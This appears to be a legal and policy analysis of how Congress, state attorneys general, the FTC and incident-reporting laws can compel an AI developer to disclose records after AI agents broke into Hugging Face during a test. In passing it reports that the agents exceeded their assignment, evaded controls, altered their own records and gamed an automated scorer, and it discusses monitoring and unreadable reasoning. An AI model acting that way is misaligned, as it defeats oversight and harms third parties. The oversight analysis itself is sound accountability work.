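A legal duty to report also has drawbacks. A developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard, so the law would also have to require it to keep records and search them. Lawyers may also hand over only what the law requires. OpenAI supplied the last 1,200 transcripts without being obliged to, and a company just complying with a statute might have stopped at the first 285. Protecting extra material that a developer volunteers might help, but some loss of goodwill seems likely.

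Legislators can reduce the penalty for disclosing incidents without waiting for a law. Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal all wrote to companies that had already disclosed an incident. If a committee asked every frontier developer to report how many incidents it had found in the past year, companies would gain less by staying silent.

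## Compelling answers: subpoenas, hearings and contempt

Congress can use a subpoena, a legally enforceable order, to require a private company to produce documents and its staff to testify. But only some members can start the process, enforcement usually takes a vote of the full House or Senate, and court proceedings can add many months. Of the members who wrote to OpenAI in 2026, Hawley was the best placed to issue a subpoena.

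### Why a minority member's letter binds nobody

Each house of Congress has the power to compel evidence and delegates it to committees. Individual members do not hold this power, even when many of them sign a letter together. The Next Web notes that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not legally compel a response.

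Minority members have other tools. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, complains that Democrats have argued about how hard to fight without specifying those tools. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rules of Procedure* (2025) allow minority members to call witnesses of their choice for at least one day of a hearing. A federal statute also allows any five members of that committee, or any seven members of the House oversight committee, to request information from an executive agency. They could use it to ask what OpenAI has told the government, but the statute doesn't apply to OpenAI itself, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce it.

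### Jurisdiction and legislative purpose

To compel testimony, a committee needs jurisdiction over the subject and a legislative purpose. The Supreme Court explained why in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), after a banker ignored a Senate committee's subpoenas. It held that Congress can compel private citizens to testify because it can't legislate well without information.

Jurisdiction should not be a problem for Hawley. The Senate resolution printed with the committee's rules authorises the committee and its subcommittees to investigate crime that affects national safety. It mentions computer fraud and covers the records of any corporation. A break-in by AI agents falls easily within that authority, even though Hawley's subcommittee is nominally about disaster management.

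Committees need to take a little more care over legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned the conviction of a labour organiser who had refused to name former Communists to a House committee. The committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how its questions related to that subject. The Court also said that Congress has no power to expose people for the sake of exposure. A committee should therefore write down which laws it is considering and explain how each request relates to them.

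Hawley could do this without much trouble. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he argues AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Records of what OpenAI's staff knew in June and July are clearly relevant to that proposal. Basing a subpoena on Blumenthal's suggestion that the break-ins could be a federal crime would be riskier, because the Court said in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that Congress may not issue subpoenas for law enforcement. *Mazars* also set a stricter test for subpoenas, but only for a president's personal papers, so OpenAI could not rely on it.

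### Who can sign the order

Committees set their own procedures within the rules of each house. The table is based on the committee rules and the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The "ranking member" is the senior member from the minority party. Most of the Senate waiting periods exclude weekends.

| Body | Who can authorise a subpoena | Notice |
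|---|---|---|
| Hawley's Senate subcommittee | The chair, if the ranking member approves or does not object within two days; otherwise the members by vote | Two days to the full committee's leaders |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The chair alone | 72 hours to the ranking member |
| Senate Commerce | The chair, if the ranking member approves or does not object within 72 hours; otherwise the members by vote | None beyond the 72 hours |
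| Senate Judiciary | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or the members by vote | None specified |
| House Homeland Security | The chair alone | Notice to the ranking member, with 24 hours' consultation where practicable |
| House Energy and Commerce | The chair alone | Notice to the ranking member, with 72 hours' consultation where practicable |

Hawley's subcommittee can issue a subpoena itself. Under the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census' *Rules of Procedure* (2025), Hawley would first notify Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the ranking member. Kim seems unlikely to object, since he too has raised concerns about unreported incidents. Hawley would then notify Rand Paul and Gary Peters, the leaders of the full committee, who cannot veto the subpoena. The procedure would take about a week, or less if Hawley certified that the matter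 was urgent.

Hawley's subcommittee has two limitations. Its rule covers the production of documents "at a hearing", so he would be safer attaching the demand to a hearing date. Under the Senate resolution, only staff of the full committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can take depositions, which are sworn interviews, usually in private. Hawley would therefore need Paul's help to have OpenAI's incident responders deposed.

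Ogles, who wrote the first letter to OpenAI, is a subcommittee chairman in the majority, but the House Homeland Security Committee delegates subpoena power to the chair of the full committee. That chair could have issued a subpoena, without a vote, for the briefing Ogles wanted.

### Service and objections

Once a chair signs a subpoena, a marshal or committee staff deliver it, though a large company's lawyers will normally accept it by email. The subpoena lists the documents and their due date. Most disputes then become negotiations over search terms, batches and confidentiality. If the company objects to a request, the committee decides whether to insist.

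A company usually can't ask a judge to block a congressional subpoena before Congress tries to enforce it. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group tried to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its records from its bank. The Supreme Court refused because the Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned in court about legislative acts. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* describes the result as "virtually no pre-enforcement review" in most circumstances. A company that wants a judge to review the subpoena generally has to refuse to comply and wait for Congress to act.

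*Eastland* also shows that a committee can subpoena someone other than the company it is investigating. If METR and Redwood Research still have a copy of their private report to OpenAI, a committee could subpoena it from them, and a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not excuse them from complying. They might welcome a subpoena, since they would no longer have to choose between OpenAI and Congress. But other developers might become more reluctant to give them access, so a committee should probably seek the report from OpenAI first.

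### Three ways to enforce it

*Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) explains that Congress can use contempt to punish someone, to make them comply or to remove an obstruction. A committee seeking records mainly wants compliance, but the best-known method is poorly suited to securing it.

| Method | Who must act | Possible result | Main drawback |
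|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate, then a federal prosecutor | A fine and one to twelve months in jail | It doesn't produce the documents |
| Senate civil action | The full Senate, then a federal court in Washington | A court order, with penalties for disobeying it | It is slow |
| Inherent contempt | The full House or Senate | Detention by Congress's own officers | Congress has not used it since the 1930s |

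Criminal contempt depends on the Justice Department. The statute describes taking a case to a grand jury as the prosecutor's "duty", but the department claims discretion, and in 2022 it declined to charge two former White House aides whom the House had held in contempt. Even successful prosecutions may not help an inquiry. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House committee, which had shut down by then without getting their testimony.

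Civil enforcement is more useful against a company. A statute lets the Senate ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance, and the judge can hold a company that disobeys in contempt and fine it until it produces the documents. The statute covers private companies but not federal officials acting in their official capacity. The House has no equivalent statute. It has sued executive officials without one, but a company would probably dispute its right to sue, and resolving that would take time.

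The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* notes that inherent contempt remains available "subject to practical limitations". The Senate used this power to arrest the banker in *McGrain*, but it seems unlikely to have its sergeant at arms detain an AI executive such as Sam Altman.

### Trade secrets and lawyers

A company can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because the documents contain trade secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for most of its redactions. That would be a reason for a committee to handle the records carefully, but not a legal ground for withholding them.

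Committees can offer some protection for confidential information. When Sen. Josh Hawley demanded records from chatbot companies in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. Senate rules also allow a committee to close a hearing to protect trade secrets that the government obtained in confidence, if a majority votes in public to do so. Senators who leak confidential committee business risk expulsion, and employees who do so risk dismissal.

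A developer can reasonably worry that this isn't enough, because the same constitutional protection that stops courts from blocking subpoenas also makes it very hard to sue a senator who reads a secret aloud in a hearing. The developer should therefore negotiate the terms before handing anything over.

Claims of attorney-client privilege are harder to predict. Committees have traditionally held that they may honour the privilege but don't have to. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep such privileges. The remark did not decide the case, so whether committees must honour the privilege is still somewhat open.

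OpenAI could plausibly claim privilege for the notes and drafts that outside lawyers and their experts produced during its internal inquiry. The claim would be much weaker for the June alerts, the staff tickets and the approval of the July restart, because staff created those in the ordinary course of their work. A committee should ask for these records first and require a log listing the date, author and recipients of every document that OpenAI withholds as privileged. Even without the documents, the log might show, for instance, that OpenAI's lawyers were discussing the German wiki in August.

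Lawyers can also affect what witnesses say. The chair of the full Homeland Security Committee can rule that a company's lawyer has a conflict of interest in representing an employee and require the employee to use a personal lawyer instead. That could matter for an engineer who warned about the message board in May and whose managers did nothing.

### When a bad answer is a crime

A developer can commit a crime in a written reply even if nobody has issued a subpoena or put anyone under oath. Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to lie about something material in an investigation or review that a committee or subcommittee conducts under its authority. A separate section makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, which can include making misleading statements or concealing or destroying documents. The maximum sentence for either crime is normally five years.

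Hawley's letter almost certainly qualifies, since he wrote as chairman and announced an investigation, but Casar's probably doesn't, because no committee authorised it. OpenAI therefore faced more legal risk in answering Hawley's 16 questions than Casar's 23, though it could lawfully have ignored both letters.

These laws don't make it a crime to decline a voluntary request, and an omission is much harder to prosecute than a false statement. A company that knows of another incident risks prosecution if it writes "we have identified no other incidents", but is fairly safe if it doesn't mention the subject. This is another reason for legislators to ask questions that call for a number, a date or the word "none".

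### The Backpage precedent

The best precedent for a fight with OpenAI is probably the Senate's case against Backpage, a classified advertising website. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted to know how Backpage screened advertisements for sex trafficking, and first asked the company to provide information voluntarily.

| Date | Event | Days since the first subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2015 | The subcommittee subpoenas the company | 0 |
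| 1 October 2015 | It withdraws that subpoena and issues a narrower one to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive | 86 |
| 3 November 2015 | It overrules Ferrer's objections | 119 |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing | 135 |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate votes 96–0 to go to court | 254 |
| 29 March 2016 | The Senate's lawyers file the case | 266 |
| 5 August 2016 | A judge orders Ferrer to produce the documents | 395 |
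| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to suspend the order | 434 |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on its findings | 553 |
| 16 May 2017 | An appeals court dismisses Ferrer's appeal as moot | 679 |

Backpage eventually produced more than a million pages of documents, which showed that the company had edited advertisements before publishing them to remove words that pointed to crimes. Correspondence alone would not have produced that finding, so the effort to compel the documents was worthwhile.

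The judge also ruled that Ferrer had waived attorney-client privilege by claiming it too late. The appeals court vacated the lower court's orders, which makes them weaker as precedent. But it dismissed the appeal on grounds very favourable to Congress, holding that courts can't order a committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing documents it has already obtained.

If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI on 4 January 2027 and the case moved at the same speed, a judge would order production in early February 2028. AI companies release models much faster than that. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's public models at the time of the Hugging Face incident, and about five months later Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* linked to a test of GPT-6.2 Astra. By 2028, the internal research model might be mainly of historical interest.

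A case against OpenAI could go more slowly than the Senate's case against Backpage. Nobody in the Senate wanted to defend Backpage, whereas OpenAI has political allies and could argue that it had already published a 37-page report. But the Senate took 254 days to authorise the Backpage case, and the court then needed only 129 days to issue its order. A committee that drafted a narrow subpoena and got a vote within two months could have an order in around 200 days.

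The delay harms some requests more than others. A ticket from 27 June will be just as informative in 2028, provided OpenAI keeps it. But a committee that wants experiments on the deactivated model, or wants to know whether a forthcoming model is safe to release, can't wait that long. The threat of a subpoena may still get some records sooner, since a public contempt vote would embarrass a company that is asking Congress for regulation.

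### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on the incident the day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists as witnesses Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, also spoke.

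Altman could decline because Hawley had only invited him. Liu attributes the account of his refusal to Hawley. A subpoena would have exposed Altman to contempt if he refused, as it did Ferrer. But Altman might not have been the most useful witness, because a chief executive can often truthfully say he doesn't know. The people who let the June run continue and approved the July restart could say much more about those decisions.

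Painter urged the government and AI companies to share more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and how often agents misbehave. Krishnan reports that several senators supported him on incident reporting. Painter also said that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If he is right, even a developer that answers honestly may not know about all of its own incidents.

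Kim, not Painter or Hobbhahn, warned that policymakers don't know the full scale of the problem because many incidents may never become public. Neither Liu nor Krishnan reports that any witness estimated the number of such incidents.

On access, Hobbhahn mainly asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways humans can't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

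Much of what outsiders know about the July incident comes from explanations the agents wrote in readable English. After a future incident, a committee might spend a year obtaining transcripts it can't understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution to this problem yet.

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. The witnesses gave senators useful expert opinion, but accounts of the hearing mention no current OpenAI employee, and Hawley could not question anyone who had made the company's decisions. It is unclear how OpenAI answered his letter or whether he has since sought a subpoena. Congress did question Nvidia executive Jensen Huang at one private and one public hearing in December, but about a suspected Chinese spy, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

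The Next Web reports that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with a researcher who had investigated the incident. Like the briefing Ogles requested, it would give outsiders little information to check.

### Testing the product without permission

Congress can learn some things about AI models without asking the developer. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a November 2026 report. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the tests. Tom's Guide reports that all four chatbots applied their safety restrictions at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

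The GAO tested what the public could use, and the companies could not choose the data or prepare for the test. The GAO published the report while Hassan's party was in the minority, so such testing is one of the few strong tools that don't depend on a committee chair.

OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its safeguards had improved considerably since then. That may well be true, but a company could say the same about almost any published test. The GAO could repeat a sample of its tests on the current models shortly before publication and report whether the safeguards had improved.

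Covert tests of a public chatbot would not have revealed the Hugging Face incident, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never released. The GAO also has no general power to demand a private company's internal records. It can subpoena them only where a law or an agreement already gives it access, as some government contracts do.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can fill some of that gap. OpenAI staff have already told reporters about earlier incidents and about resistance to widening the internal investigation. They could tell a committee which records exist and what the company calls them, which would make a subpoena far more precise.

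There is some precedent for hearing testimony from AI company insiders. Hendrix (2024) lists William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, among the witnesses at a September 2024 Senate hearing on the views of AI insiders. Saunders had already left the company, whereas current employees have more recent knowledge but much more to lose by testifying.

Federal law protects AI whistleblowers only in some cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud to any member of Congress, including a minority member. But OpenAI isn't listed, and an agent's escape from a sandbox isn't necessarily fraud. Senators introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the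 state's attorney general or a "federal authority". It is unclear whether that phrase includes a congressional committee.

A committee can reduce the risk by subpoenaing an employee who is willing to talk. The employee can then say that the law required the testimony, and a confidentiality agreement with the company is not a valid reason to refuse. The committee should still protect the employee's identity for as long as it can, since few people at OpenAI would have known about the message board in May.

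### How to run an investigation

Outside groups have mostly urged Congress to investigate and said less about how. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called on 31 July for an immediate investigation that would examine whether frontier AI testing needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations and experts backed the letter, and mentions a call for OpenAI to testify.

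The letter attributes the incident to four things OpenAI controlled: the model's capabilities, the test environment, the agents' objectives and the safeguards. Each could be a separate line of inquiry with its own records and witnesses. The outside investigators covered the objectives fairly well, but their scope did not include how well the safeguards worked.

*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the government should evaluate systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. This is also good legal advice, because an inquiry into what rules the industry needs has an obvious legislative purpose. Such an inquiry would justify asking Anthropic and other developers for the same records, which would help Congress find out whether OpenAI was unusually careless or just more exposed than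 the others.

A sensible committee would start with the requests that are hardest to refuse. It could ask OpenAI, in the committee's name, to preserve its records and produce a short list of existing documents about the June and July decisions. If OpenAI refused, the committee could subpoena just those documents and depose the staff who wrote them. It would then have specific questions for Altman. Starting with a demand for every log would give OpenAI's lawyers far more to object to.

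### What the elections change

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027, according to the Associated Press. They will then chair the committees in both houses, which will give them subpoena power. Casar will be in the majority, but his letters still won't be binding unless he becomes a chair or persuades one to act.

Hassan has said one of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's first hearings will be about AI's risk to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Blumenthal may matter more for the Hugging Face inquiry. When Democrats last controlled the Senate, he chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which pursued Backpage. If he chairs it again, he could follow up his seven questions with depositions and a subpoena.

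Hawley will lose his chairmanship but still have some influence. If he becomes the ranking member and the subcommittee keeps its current rules, a Democratic chair will be able to issue a subpoena without a vote as long as Hawley approves or does not object. He and Blumenthal asked OpenAI for many of the same things, so they would probably cooperate.

Each committee adopts its own rules for the new Congress, so some of these procedures may change. According to Bloomberg Law, senators gave the Republican chair of Homeland Security the power to issue subpoenas alone in 2025, a major expansion of the chair's authority. Democrats will have to decide whether to keep it. They may also create a new Senate committee for AI, which could concentrate expertise but would take time to hire staff and establish its jurisdiction.

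House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so one issued in December 2026 would expire within weeks. The Senate is a continuing body, and its 2025 resolution allowed the Homeland Security Committee's subpoenas from the previous Congress to continue. A Senate subpoena issued before January would therefore have a better chance of remaining in force in the next Congress.

The elections don't change who runs the Justice Department. President Trump has opposed measures that might hold back the AI industry, so his prosecutors may be unwilling to bring a contempt case against one of its leading companies. The Senate can bring a civil action without them, but it has to vote to do so, and that vote would be much easier to win with at least a few Republicans who agree with Hawley.

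## What state, federal and foreign authorities can compel

As far as public records show, Congress has not subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but Alabama did so 30 days after the company's first public notice. California followed at the end of September, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, in October. California, New York and the European Union also require developers by law to report some incidents without being asked, but the laws define those incidents narrowly and the public rarely sees the reports.

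### Who has subpoenaed what

State attorneys general can generally subpoena a company they are investigating without a vote or a judge's approval. If the company refuses to comply, they can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Demand | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama attorney general | 20 August | Answers and documents from OpenAI under 16 requests | Due on 14 September; unclear what OpenAI produced |
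| California attorney general | About 30 September | Information from OpenAI on cybersecurity incidents and risks | The state sued on 16 November |
| FTC | 14 October | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | No formal action by 4 November |
| FTC | 26 October | Testimony from Anthropic executives | No date announced by 4 November |

Iowa's attorney general also leads a group of 15 states seeking information about the break-in, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. An earlier, separate multistate subpoena, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, concerned possible harm to OpenAI's users.

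### Alabama's subpoena

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is public in full and could be a useful starting point for anyone drafting a demand to a developer. It relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it, and everyone who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. It also demands all material on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. These requests directly concern the decisions of June and July, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess.

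The instructions close several of the gaps that OpenAI left in its reply to Casar:

- If OpenAI has nothing on a request, it must say so.
- If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must describe it and explain who destroyed it, when and why. This should cover the message board that OpenAI says it wiped on 6 July.
- OpenAI may not mask any part of a document unless it claims a legal privilege, and it must log each privileged item.
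- OpenAI must preserve relevant records and add to its answers as it finds more.
- Whoever compiled the response must swear that the search was complete and that the answers are "in no way misleading".

Alabama's subpoena defines the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's timeline as they stood on particular dates in August, so later edits can't change what the subpoena covers. The definition also includes any unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents in July, so it covers the 19 July attack on the company's own systems. Two further requests cover other incidents, with no start date.

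The subpoena's main weakness is that its requests are so broad. "All Documents relating to" the intrusion would include every transcript and all 1.2 million message-board entries. The default format is page images, which suit emails better than transcripts. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, each would fill about 1,500 pages, and the 1,300 transcripts that the outside investigators received would fill almost two million pages. The subpoena lets OpenAI produce databases in their original form, and Alabama should insist on that. Even then, a state consumer office would need a lot of computing power to read the material, and OpenAI could easily argue that the subpoena is too burdensome.

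Three weeks before the documents were due, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced the subpoena as part of an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight".

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Unlike Alabama, he did not publish the requests. The announcement described them only as "additional questions regarding cybersecurity incidents and risks" and cited no statute. The usual basis would be the state's Government Code, which lets the attorney general subpoena records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The same code generally makes it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information obtained this way, although they can use it in court.

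After California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, a company spokesperson said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Attorney General Bonta sued about 47 days later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

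If this is accurate, OpenAI treated a subpoena much as it had treated Casar's letter. Companies often produce documents in stages, and 47 days is not long for a large search. But the redactions are hard to explain, because OpenAI had already sent these messages to people outside the company. It may have wanted to protect victims who were still securing their systems, which would be a reason to withhold their names from the public but seems a poor one for withholding them from a state's chief law enforcement officer.

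California got a figure that Congress did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked for almost exactly this in August, in question 13, but OpenAI gave him no figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly warns that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction doesn't state the period covered or what OpenAI counts as losing control. The Hugging Face incident, which involved about 700 agents, might count as one case. Anyone who cites the figure should ask for the list of cases behind it.

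The complaint presents one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That is roughly right about the break-in, but it omits the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches. But the statement about constructive engagement is too general to answer the specific complaint about what OpenAI produced.

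Bonta's two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fines, which IBTimes UK puts at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, may matter less. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

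The lawsuit may be more useful than the subpoena to anyone seeking records. The state can now demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath in pre-trial discovery, and a judge can settle disputes over trade secrets. Most of that material stays private at first, but California courts generally let the public see evidence filed for a hearing or trial unless a judge finds a strong reason to seal it.

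### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. The FTC Act also lets it demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone likely to have relevant material, and ask a federal court to enforce the demand if the recipient refuses.

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands. They exceed 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

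On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but that the agency would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests the FTC could make the companies testify "before Congress". This appears to be a mistake, because the FTC takes testimony for its own investigations, normally in private.

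*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation also covers METR. CBS News reports that the agency plans to subpoena third parties later. A demand to METR could require it to hand over drafts, OpenAI's comments on them and perhaps the fuller private report. It might also make other nonprofits more reluctant to investigate incidents.

Given its purpose, the FTC is likely to focus on whether the companies took reasonable precautions and whether they misled consumers about safety. The decision to let the June test run continue bears on the first question. But an escape that harmed no consumer would interest the FTC less than it would a committee writing safety rules.

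Infobae reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has already said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This oversimplifies the Hugging Face incident, in which many agents recognised that they were exceeding their assignment, but it does support his view that developers should be liable for the harm their tests cause.

The agency's independence is also open to question. President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, and the two remaining members are Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. If the FTC dropped the investigation quietly, outsiders would know little about what it had found, because the FTC Act exempts material it obtains by compulsion from public records requests.

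### What the incident laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require the developer to act first, by recognising a reportable incident and notifying an authority. SB 53 and the EU duty are in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident", in four categories described below | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
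| RAISE Act, as amended (not yet in force) | Closely follows SB 53 | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act (duty in force since August 2025) | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

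SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. Its four categories of critical safety incident are:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury.
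2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

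A report under SB 53 can be very short. The developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use of a model. A committee that obtained such a report might learn less from it than from OpenAI's blog post.

SB 53 has a good rule on redaction. A developer may redact documents it publishes under the law's transparency section to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of information removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

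But the rule applies to the developer's published safety framework and its reports on new models. It almost certainly did not cover OpenAI's August technical report, which the company published voluntarily, or the outside investigators' report, which was not OpenAI's document. If it had, "intellectual property" alone would probably have been too vague to justify most of the redactions.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries may be more informative than an incident report, because nearly all the July agents ran on an unreleased model. The summary that covers July 2026 should show whether OpenAI changed its view of the risk after the break-in. The public can't obtain it, because SB 53 exempts the summaries and the incident reports from the state's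 public records law.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028. An audit could find a weak monitoring system before the next break-in, but an annual check is a slow way to learn about a particular incident. The first audit would come at least 17 months after an incident in July 2026. In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked AI companies for a voluntary safety pact, saying that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

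### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face incident

SB 53's first three categories don't fit, since nobody has reported a death or injury and the damage appears to be far below $1 billion. The fourth might, because agents evaded controls and altered some of their own records, which looks like deception. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI's first notice, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, described an internal test of "cyber capabilities".

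OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, or that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The second argument seems weak, given that hundreds of agents jointly attacked a real company. But the developer makes the initial judgement, and an office that receives no report has little to review. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report.

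If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the SB 53 deadline was 4 August. The RAISE Act would have required a report to New York by 23 July if it had been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have produced an earlier warning.

A reporting deadline could have made a difference for the early signals. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the takeover that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, New York would have had a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The amended RAISE Act probably wouldn't have covered the takeover, because nobody had been hurt and the evidence of deception was thinner. The broader version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have fit much better, because it covered a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical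 harm.

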